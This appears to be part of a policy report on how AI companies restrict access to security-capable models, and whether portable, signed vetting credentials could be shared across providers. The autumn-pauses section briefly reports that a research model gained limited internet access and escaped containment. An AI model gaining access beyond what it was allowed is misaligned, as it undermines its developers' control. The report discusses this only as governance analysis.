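A week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI pursued the customers Anthropic had left out, offering them its own security model. It admitted far more people than Anthropic had, but it checked them first, whereas in a simple race to the bottom it would have sold the model to everyone Anthropic had left out.

The episode shows that competition does not always destroy restraint within days, but not that competition produced the restraint. OpenAI's vetting pilot predated Glasswing, so it was not simply copying. Both companies may have feared governments or blame for an attack, and in Besanson's model a company can have a purely commercial reason to hold back a strong model. Nobody knows what Anthropic would have done with no close rival or with five. The race model is also about whether companies slow the research that leads to the next model, which is a different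 decision from restricting who can buy an existing one.

### OpenAI's clause about other developers

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, OpenAI said that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to first confirm that the risk had really changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

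This reasoning is defensible because, in Besanson's terms, a restriction prevents less of the expected damage when attackers can get the same help elsewhere, but burdens honest users just as much. However, it lets one careless company lower the standard for several careful ones, and the more companies there are, the more likely it is that one will be careless. If each independently has a 10% chance of releasing a dangerous model without safeguards, the chance that at least one does so is 19% with two companies, 41% with five and 65% with ten. More rivals could therefore mean weaker safeguards even without the race to release that the race model describes.

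Moonshot may have come close to meeting the condition in November, when it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found comparable to Mythos 5 on several simulated networks. Moonshot had removed some hacking skill in training, but it had no way to vet who downloaded the model. OpenAI still limited access to GPT-6 Cyber, which it launched that month, to some Daybreak Red customers. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI would keep its restrictions under competition, because GPT-6 Cyber is its strongest security model and Kimi may offer attackers little by comparison.

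The clause may no longer be in force. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough, with a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. The 2025 text is best read as a record of what one leading company thought reasonable then. It gave OpenAI the option to weaken safeguards but doesn't show that OpenAI did so.

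### The autumn pauses

Each company also stopped some of its own work this autumn while the other carried on. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining (the first large stage of building a model) for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment (making a model act as its developers intend) and was not prompted by an incident. Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its misuse filters improve.

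The companies lost time and sales by making these decisions, which counts against the idea that rivalry forces every developer to go as fast as it can. The decisions fit the version of the race model in which teams know each other's capabilities and a team well ahead of the next has room to be careful. They also fit explanations that don't involve competition. OpenAI paused after its own containment failed, which could have harmed OpenAI itself, and it might have paused regardless of how many rivals it had.

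The pauses were also small. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that its training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A company can accept such a small delay without risking its position, so the pauses do not show how it would behave if caution meant falling behind.

Amodei's proposals to lawmakers bear more directly on that. They would make every frontier developer wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei presumably wants a law because a company that waited alone would fall behind its rivals, which is the mechanism in the race model. The Trump administration's charge of moat-digging could apply here too, since a compulsory wait would stop a challenger from catching up by moving faster. The rule could both make the race safer and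 protect the companies that are winning it.

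## Whether portable or third-party credentials would solve the problem

A portable credential is proof of vetting that a customer can show to several providers. The issuer vets the customer and signs the credential, and a relying party is a provider that accepts it. If several providers accepted the same credential, the testing firm would avoid most of its second application, much as a nurse covered by the nurses' compact does not need a second licence.

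No AI providers appear to share a credential yet. The detailed proposals come from biology, where one hackathon project produced a prototype. Anthropic comes closest in practice by counting certificates from outside bodies as evidence. Experience in medicine, government and banking suggests that separate organisations can share documents fairly easily but still make their own decisions.

### How an approval would travel

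The fullest working example is KYR-Bio, a prototype for biology researchers that Chew describes in *Know Your Researcher Bio* (2026). For the forty-person testing firm, the same steps would run like this:

1. The firm sends an issuer its registration papers, its testers' qualifications and an account of its work. A reviewer decides what to approve, for example authorised penetration testing until 30 June 2027.
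2. The issuer writes the approval into a small digital file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature against the issuer's published key, and changing one character of the file makes the check fail.
3. The firm keeps the file in a wallet, a program that also holds a secret key of the firm's own. The issuer has tied the file to that key.
4. When the firm applies to a provider, the provider sends a random challenge and the wallet signs it. A thief who had copied only the file could not do this.
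5. The provider checks the issuer's signature, whether it recognises the issuer, whether the issuer has revoked the credential, the expiry date, the firm's answer to the challenge, and whether the approved scope covers the request.
6. If every check passes, the provider applies its own rules. It can still refuse the firm or ask a person to look.

The provider learns a pseudonym, the scope and level of the approval, its expiry date and its status. The passport scans and the reviewer's notes stay with the issuer.

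The issuer revokes credentials through a published list of ones and zeros. Each credential has its own place in the list, and the issuer cancels it by changing that place from 0 to 1. Providers download the whole list, so the issuer cannot tell which customer they are looking up. KYR-Bio rejects any list more than five minutes old and turns the customer away if it cannot fetch a fresh one. This is the safer choice against criminals, but an outage at the issuer would lock honest customers out of every provider at once.

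The prototype passed all 22 verification tests and routed all eight invented applicants as expected. Chew points out that these tests check the program's logic and do not show that reviewers would classify real applicants correctly. Three demonstration sites accepted the credential, but none belonged to a real provider.

Existing sign-in software is also an obstacle. *xChk* (2026), which presents a system meant to address this, notes that thousands of applications sign users in through two common standards, OAuth and OpenID Connect, and that credentials of this kind do not fit into them. Companies such as Persona check documents but do not act as general sign-in services, so Persona can examine the same firm for both OpenAI and Anthropic without giving the firm anything it could show to a third provider.

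### What it would save

If 2,000 security firms each wanted approval from four providers, separate vetting would take 8,000 reviews, while a shared issuer would need 2,000. Most firms won't want four providers, so the reduction would be smaller. If they want 1.5 on average, separate vetting takes 3,000 reviews and a shared issuer cuts that by a third. Sharing would also help firms that now stop at one provider because a second application is a nuisance, but these review counts don't include that benefit.

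In the earlier invented example, a second approval cost the testing firm $6,000 in staff time and $4,000 for a lawyer. A credential would not reduce the legal cost, since each provider would keep its own terms. If it saved two thirds of the staff time, the second approval would cost $6,000 instead of $10,000, a saving of 40%. For the lone researcher, who spent six hours and $60 on a security key, cutting the six hours to one would reduce the cost from $360 to $110, a larger saving of 69%.

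Small providers would gain less, because they would still have to monitor customers themselves. If reviewing made up a third of the fixed costs in the earlier example, handing it to a shared issuer would leave the small provider spending 29 times as much per customer as the large one. But a specialist would find it easier to win customers. The firm that wanted to try a small company's reverse-engineering tool would spend $6,000 on approval, instead of $10,000, to place $20,000 of work.

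Speed might matter more than these sums. A Red Team application at Anthropic takes weeks, while a computer can check the signature on a credential in well under a second. A firm that lost its main provider overnight, as Anthropic's customers did in June, could switch to another the same day if the new provider did not require its own review.

### Proposals from biology and beyond

In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose that research institutions vet scientists who want to use restricted biology tools. A scientist would apply through a university, hospital or company laboratory, which would confirm the scientist's identity and the purpose of the work. The company hosting the tool would keep its own list of institutions it trusted to do this. Feldman et al. argue that software cannot yet reliably tell whether a newly designed protein is dangerous, so it makes more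 sense to check whether the person designing it is trustworthy, as banks do with their customers.

They borrow the division of labour from American laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens. The government decides which organisms to restrict and bars certain people from handling them, and the laboratory decides which of its staff get access from day to day.

This plan does not use a portable signed credential, but each researcher needs to be vetted only once. If a university has fifty researchers who want tools from four hosts, vetting by each host separately takes 200 reviews. Under the plan, the university vets the fifty researchers and each host makes one decision about the university.

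Institutions have a reason to be careful, since a university that kept vouching for people who misused a tool could lose access for everybody. But each host would choose which institutions to trust, so a new company, or a good laboratory in a country the host knew little about, might struggle to win its trust. Independent researchers would need a sponsor willing to risk its own standing. Feldman and colleagues accept this, since they see little reason for people outside any institution to use tools that could design a pandemic agent. Chew worries more about independent and poorly funded researchers, and would let them offer alternative evidence.

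The institutional route looks worse in cybersecurity, because freelancers find many software flaws. Feldman and colleagues say hosts could adopt the plan immediately without a new law, but they report no trial of it.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit that also works on biological threats, has published a broader scheme, Carter's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*. It draws on interviews with more than 20 experts and proposes stricter access rules for riskier tools. Platforms would apply criteria for legitimate users openly and consistently. The scheme contains no shared credential, but it suggests that funders offer free or cheap computing to developers who host their tools with proper access checks. This would cover part of the cost that a small company cannot spread over many customers.

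In cybersecurity, the Comcast employees writing for Aspen Digital want public answers to five questions about advanced access:

- Who is eligible?
- What must participants do in return?
- In what order do organisations get in?
- Who convenes the process?
- Who sets the rules and the penalties?

They name possible conveners, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology and existing committees for critical industries, and say that none of this requires a licensing regime. They do not propose a credential, but one could hardly work without answers to these questions. If one provider counted confirming that an exploit runs as defensive work and another did not, the same approval would mean different things at each.

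The software proposals are further along than the institutional ones. In *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Berke, Kilian and colleagues (2026) found the same imbalance in a related project, a shared, tamper-evident log of what people design with biology tools. They judged the technology mature. The larger obstacles were that nobody had the authority to run the system, its burden would fall unevenly on researchers, and institutions had too few people to read the records. They recommend designing the governance before spending more on the technology, which seems right for credentials too.

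### What the companies share already

Six major AI companies (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) exchange some safety information as members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Under an agreement they signed in March 2025, they tell one another about ways around a model's safeguards, threats such as suspected attackers, and dangerous capabilities, but the agreement does not cover customer approvals. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes the arrangement as deliberately narrow, with legal safeguards for intellectual property and antitrust compliance, and limits on how recipients may use the information.

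OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls for companies to share abuse patterns faster, through the Forum or something like it. For small hospitals and water utilities that could not run a frontier model themselves, it proposes access through trusted intermediaries, such as security vendors and firms that manage other organisations' security. An intermediary spares a hospital the vetting but ties it to whichever provider the intermediary uses. The plan does not include an approval that other providers would accept.

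Some outside certificates do already count at Anthropic. A testing firm that applies for Red Team Access can prove that it does such work with any one of these, in its own name:

| Evidence | What an outsider has confirmed |
|---|---|
| CREST accreditation | An industry body has assessed the firm's testing |
| CHECK | The British government's cyber agency has approved the firm to test public-sector systems |
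| FedRAMP assessor status | The firm is qualified to assess cloud services for US agencies |
| Full membership of FIRST, the international forum of incident response teams | Other security teams have admitted the firm as a peer |
| CVE Numbering Authority listing | The firm may assign official reference numbers to software flaws |
| A recent CVE credit | The public record names the firm as the finder of a flaw |

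In-house red teams can use an ISO 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 Type II report, two common forms of outside security audit, as part of their proof. Anthropic asks applicants to link to public registries that its reviewers can check, which amounts to doing steps 2 and 5 of the credential process by hand.

A firm with CREST accreditation can show the same certificate to every provider, but the certificate does not guarantee approval, and one provider's approval does not carry over to another. Anthropic accepts either accreditation or a CVE credit as evidence, although they prove very different things. Accreditation involves an assessment of the firm, whereas a CVE credit shows that someone there found a flaw, but not whether the firm gets permission before breaking into systems.

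Customers can also download their Anthropic application as a PDF. The file does not prove approval, but a smaller provider could let applicants upload it instead of retyping the same information.

CREST looks like the most natural issuer for testing firms, because it already vets them and does not sell AI models. In July 2026 it added an optional module on the responsible use of AI in penetration testing. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* lists the first ten firms to pass, which include JUMPSEC, Packetlabs and ImmuniWeb. The list has companies from Europe, India and the United States. Ten firms are far too few for a provider to build its vetting around. If OpenAI and Anthropic both said the module would speed up an application, many more firms would presumably want it.

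### Doctors, cloud services, Aadhaar and Singapore's banks

American doctors once had to fill in a separate form for every health insurer whose patients they treated. CAQH, a non-profit that insurers set up, now runs a shared database in which a doctor enters training, licences and insurance details once and chooses which insurers may see them. Doctors pay nothing and confirm their details every few months, and more than a million clinicians use it. The database removed most of the repeated form-filling, but insurers still verify what they need to and decide for themselves whether to admit a doctor.

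FedRAMP, which the US government started in 2011, went further. An independent assessor tests a cloud service against a common security standard, one agency approves it, and other agencies can reuse the file, though each still signs its own authorisation. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Cloud Computing Security* (2019) that authorisations under the programme at 24 agencies rose from 390 to 926 between 2017 and 2019. But 15 of the 24 told the auditors that they did not always use the programme, although government policy required it. In 2022 Congress tried to encourage reuse by telling agencies to presume that an existing FedRAMP assessment is adequate.

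Getting through FedRAMP can cost a cloud company millions of dollars, which a small company finds hard to justify before it has government customers. An AI credential that satisfied the most cautious provider could likewise end up more demanding than any of the separate applications it replaced.

India built the cheapest system, Aadhaar, a national identity number linked to fingerprints and iris scans. From the early 2010s, a bank or phone company could use it to confirm a new customer's identity electronically, with a fingerprint or a one-time code, instead of collecting photocopies. Reliance Jio, a new mobile network, used it to sign up more than 100 million customers in under six months from September 2016. Shared identity checks helped this challenger, since a newcomer using paper forms could not have grown nearly as fast.

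The phone company Airtel abused the service by opening bank accounts for mobile customers without their informed consent, and the Aadhaar authority suspended Airtel's use of it in December 2017. In September 2018 India's Supreme Court stopped private companies from demanding Aadhaar checks, but Parliament allowed them again the next year on a voluntary basis. AI vetting is also harder than an Aadhaar check, because an AI provider has to decide whether somebody should have a tool for writing exploits as well as confirm who they are.

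Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, worked with commercial banks on a utility that would check each customer once on behalf of all of them. They dropped it in 2018 because they expected it to cost more than it saved. Since April 2024, six large banks there have shared narrower information through COSMIC, a platform run by the central bank. They use it to warn one another about customers who show serious signs of financial crime, and a law protects them when they do.

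Like Singapore's banks, the AI companies have so far shared warnings about attackers but not customer approvals. Warnings cover few cases and help every company that receives them, while approvals cover every customer and depend on each company's own systems and idea of acceptable risk. On this evidence, a common application form with a shared file of documents is a realistic first step, and an approval that binds every company is much less likely.

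### Wrong approvals and stolen credentials

Providers are reluctant to rely on someone else's approval largely because they could be blamed if it proves wrong. Suppose an issuer charges $500 for a review, and one approved customer in a thousand causes $10 million of damage. Covering that damage would cost the issuer an average of $10,000 per customer, twenty times its fee, so no issuer would accept full liability at that price. If the provider remains liable, it has a good reason to repeat the review, which eliminates the saving from using a third party.

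Chew's design splits responsibility between the issuer, which vouches for the facts it reviewed and the scope it approved, and each provider, which decides whether that is enough. A contract could likewise make the issuer liable for careless checking, such as never opening the company registry, and the provider liable for what its model does. That would help more with registration numbers and identity documents than with a firm's purpose, because assessing purpose takes judgement and it is hard to prove afterwards that the reviewer was careless.

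A stolen credential could give access to four providers, whereas a stolen password gives access to one. Tying the credential to a key inside a physical device makes theft much harder. OpenAI already requires such devices from individuals in its programme and first used them to protect its own staff, according to SecurityBrief. Under KYR-Bio's rules, an issuer could also cancel a stolen credential everywhere within about five minutes, while under separate vetting a firm that lost an account would have to alert each provider. Neither measure stops a dishonest employee who has the device and is authorised to use it, as Chew acknowledges.

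Theft of the issuer's own signing key would be far worse, because the thief could approve anyone. Something close to this happened in 2011, when intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued security certificates for websites, and created more than 500 false ones. Somebody used one to impersonate Google and spy on users in Iran. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt. Websites with legitimate DigiNotar certificates, including the Dutch government's, had to replace them quickly, which was possible because many other issuers were still operating.

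### Misuse reports and privacy

When providers vet customers separately, a customer banned by one can apply to the next with a clean record. Feldman and colleagues think this weakens enforcement. The ban does not deter the customer, and the provider may hesitate to impose it because a competitor would pick up the business. They propose shared exclusion lists, so that a customer who loses access at one provider loses it at the others.

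A credential could do this if the issuer revoked it for misuse, and honest customers would benefit. In the earlier invented example, 64 former customers of one provider applied to another, and 15 of them had been caught misusing the model. If the first provider had reported those 15 and the issuer had revoked their credentials, the second provider could have rejected them automatically and accepted the other 49. That would remove most of the informational lock-in.

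Shared bans would also spread mistakes. If the first provider wrongly reported 1% of its 980 honest customers, about ten of them would lose access everywhere, and ten of the 25 total bans would be wrong. Under separate vetting, those ten would lose access to one provider and could go to a rival. Shared bans therefore need human review and a way to appeal. Feldman and colleagues want a person to approve every suspension, but leave appeals to each host.

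Six companies already share warnings about suspected attackers through the Frontier Model Forum, which wants to admit more companies to the exchange. For now, a start-up outside the six gets none of these warnings, so this safety cooperation slightly favours the leading providers. Extending membership would fix that without any credential.

Protecting customers' privacy makes misuse harder to catch. *AI Identity* (2026), which discusses identity for AI agents, describes how zero-knowledge proofs let a holder show that its credential is valid without revealing anything else. Such proofs can also keep two providers from learning that they serve the same customer. A security firm would like that, since its choice of tools may reveal something about its clients. But OpenAI warns that attackers already spread their activity over several models, accounts and platforms, and providers could not piece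 such a campaign together without knowing which customers they share. As a compromise, each provider could know the customer by a different pseudonym, and only the issuer could connect the pseudonyms, after a serious report. The issuer would then hold a very sensitive record of which providers each customer uses.

### One issuer or several

If OpenAI and Anthropic both relied on one issuer, its refusal would shut an applicant out of both. Suppose a reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of honest applicants. If every provider relied on that reviewer, those 5% would have no access. If four providers vetted applicants separately and their mistakes were independent, the chance of all four refusing the same honest firm would be 0.05 to the fourth power, or 1 in 160,000. In practice the mistakes would overlap, because every provider distrusts the same unfamiliar kinds of applicant, but separate vetting would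 still let more honest firms get access to at least one provider.

The US government briefly acted as a single gatekeeper in June, when it approved the first customers for GPT-5.6. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default". In RUSI's view, the question of who may use these models was moving quietly out of open politics. A government issuer of credentials would have authority like FedRAMP's, which a private body lacks. It would also bring foreign policy into each decision, which would complicate approval for a testing firm with two Canadian staff.

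Having several issuers avoids this, and the technical standards allow it. *Recognized Entities v1.0*, from the web standards body W3C, lets any organisation publish a list of the issuers it recognises. There is no central register, and providers can choose which lists to follow. CREST could vouch for testing firms, universities for their staff, and a bug bounty platform for freelancers.

But issuers that compete for applicants have a reason to be lenient, as vehicle inspections show. In New York State, private garages carry out the required emissions test, and the state limits what they can charge. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages and found that garages with more competitors nearby passed cars considerably more often. These garages were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed, since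 the customer could easily go elsewhere. As garages could not compete much on price, they competed on leniency, which harmed people who breathed the air.

An issuer of AI credentials would be in a similar position if applicants chose and paid it. Applicants want quick approval, and any harm from a bad approval falls on other people. Much of the outside evidence that Anthropic accepts already has this weakness. A company hires and pays the auditor who writes its SOC 2 report, and testing firms pay CREST for their accreditation. The certificates still have some value, because an auditor that signs anything may lose its reputation, but the conflict of interest is a reason to check them.

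### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many factories to have an independent auditor measure their pollution, and under the normal system the factory chose the auditor and paid the fee. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants and the state's regulator. About half the plants carried on as before. For the rest, four things changed:

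- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Other engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, when 59% did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a dirty plant as clean, and the plants they audited then cut their pollution. The experiment is strong evidence that the new rules worked as a whole, but it changed them all together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

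AI providers could pay into a fund that assigns each applicant to an approved issuer at random and has another issuer repeat some of the reviews. With 2,000 reviews a year at $500 each, the fund would spend $1 million, and repeating one review in ten would add $100,000. If an issuer wrongly approved five applicants, the repeat reviews would have a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of including at least one of them. Repeating one review in five would raise that to 67%. A careless issuer would probably be caught within a year or two.

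An engineer can measure a chimney again, but someone rechecking a credential can only reread the documents and perhaps call the client named in a reference. That would catch forged papers more often than bad intentions. Gujarat's regulator had no stake in how many plants passed, while AI providers earn money from every customer that an issuer approves. Providers might prefer lenient issuers, so someone else would have to run the fund and choose what to recheck. Any agreement between providers on common criteria would also need antitrust advice, and the business review letter that Singh recommended for Glasswing would suit it well.

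The leading providers have the least commercial reason to join a portable credential scheme. Phone companies did not offer portable numbers until regulators required them to, and no regulator has proposed the equivalent for AI access. A smaller provider can act without waiting for a regulator, by accepting CREST accreditation, or evidence of a current approval from OpenAI or Anthropic, in place of most of its form. Accepting a rival's approval would mean trusting that rival's judgement, but it would also let the smaller provider take customers from the rival at very little cost.
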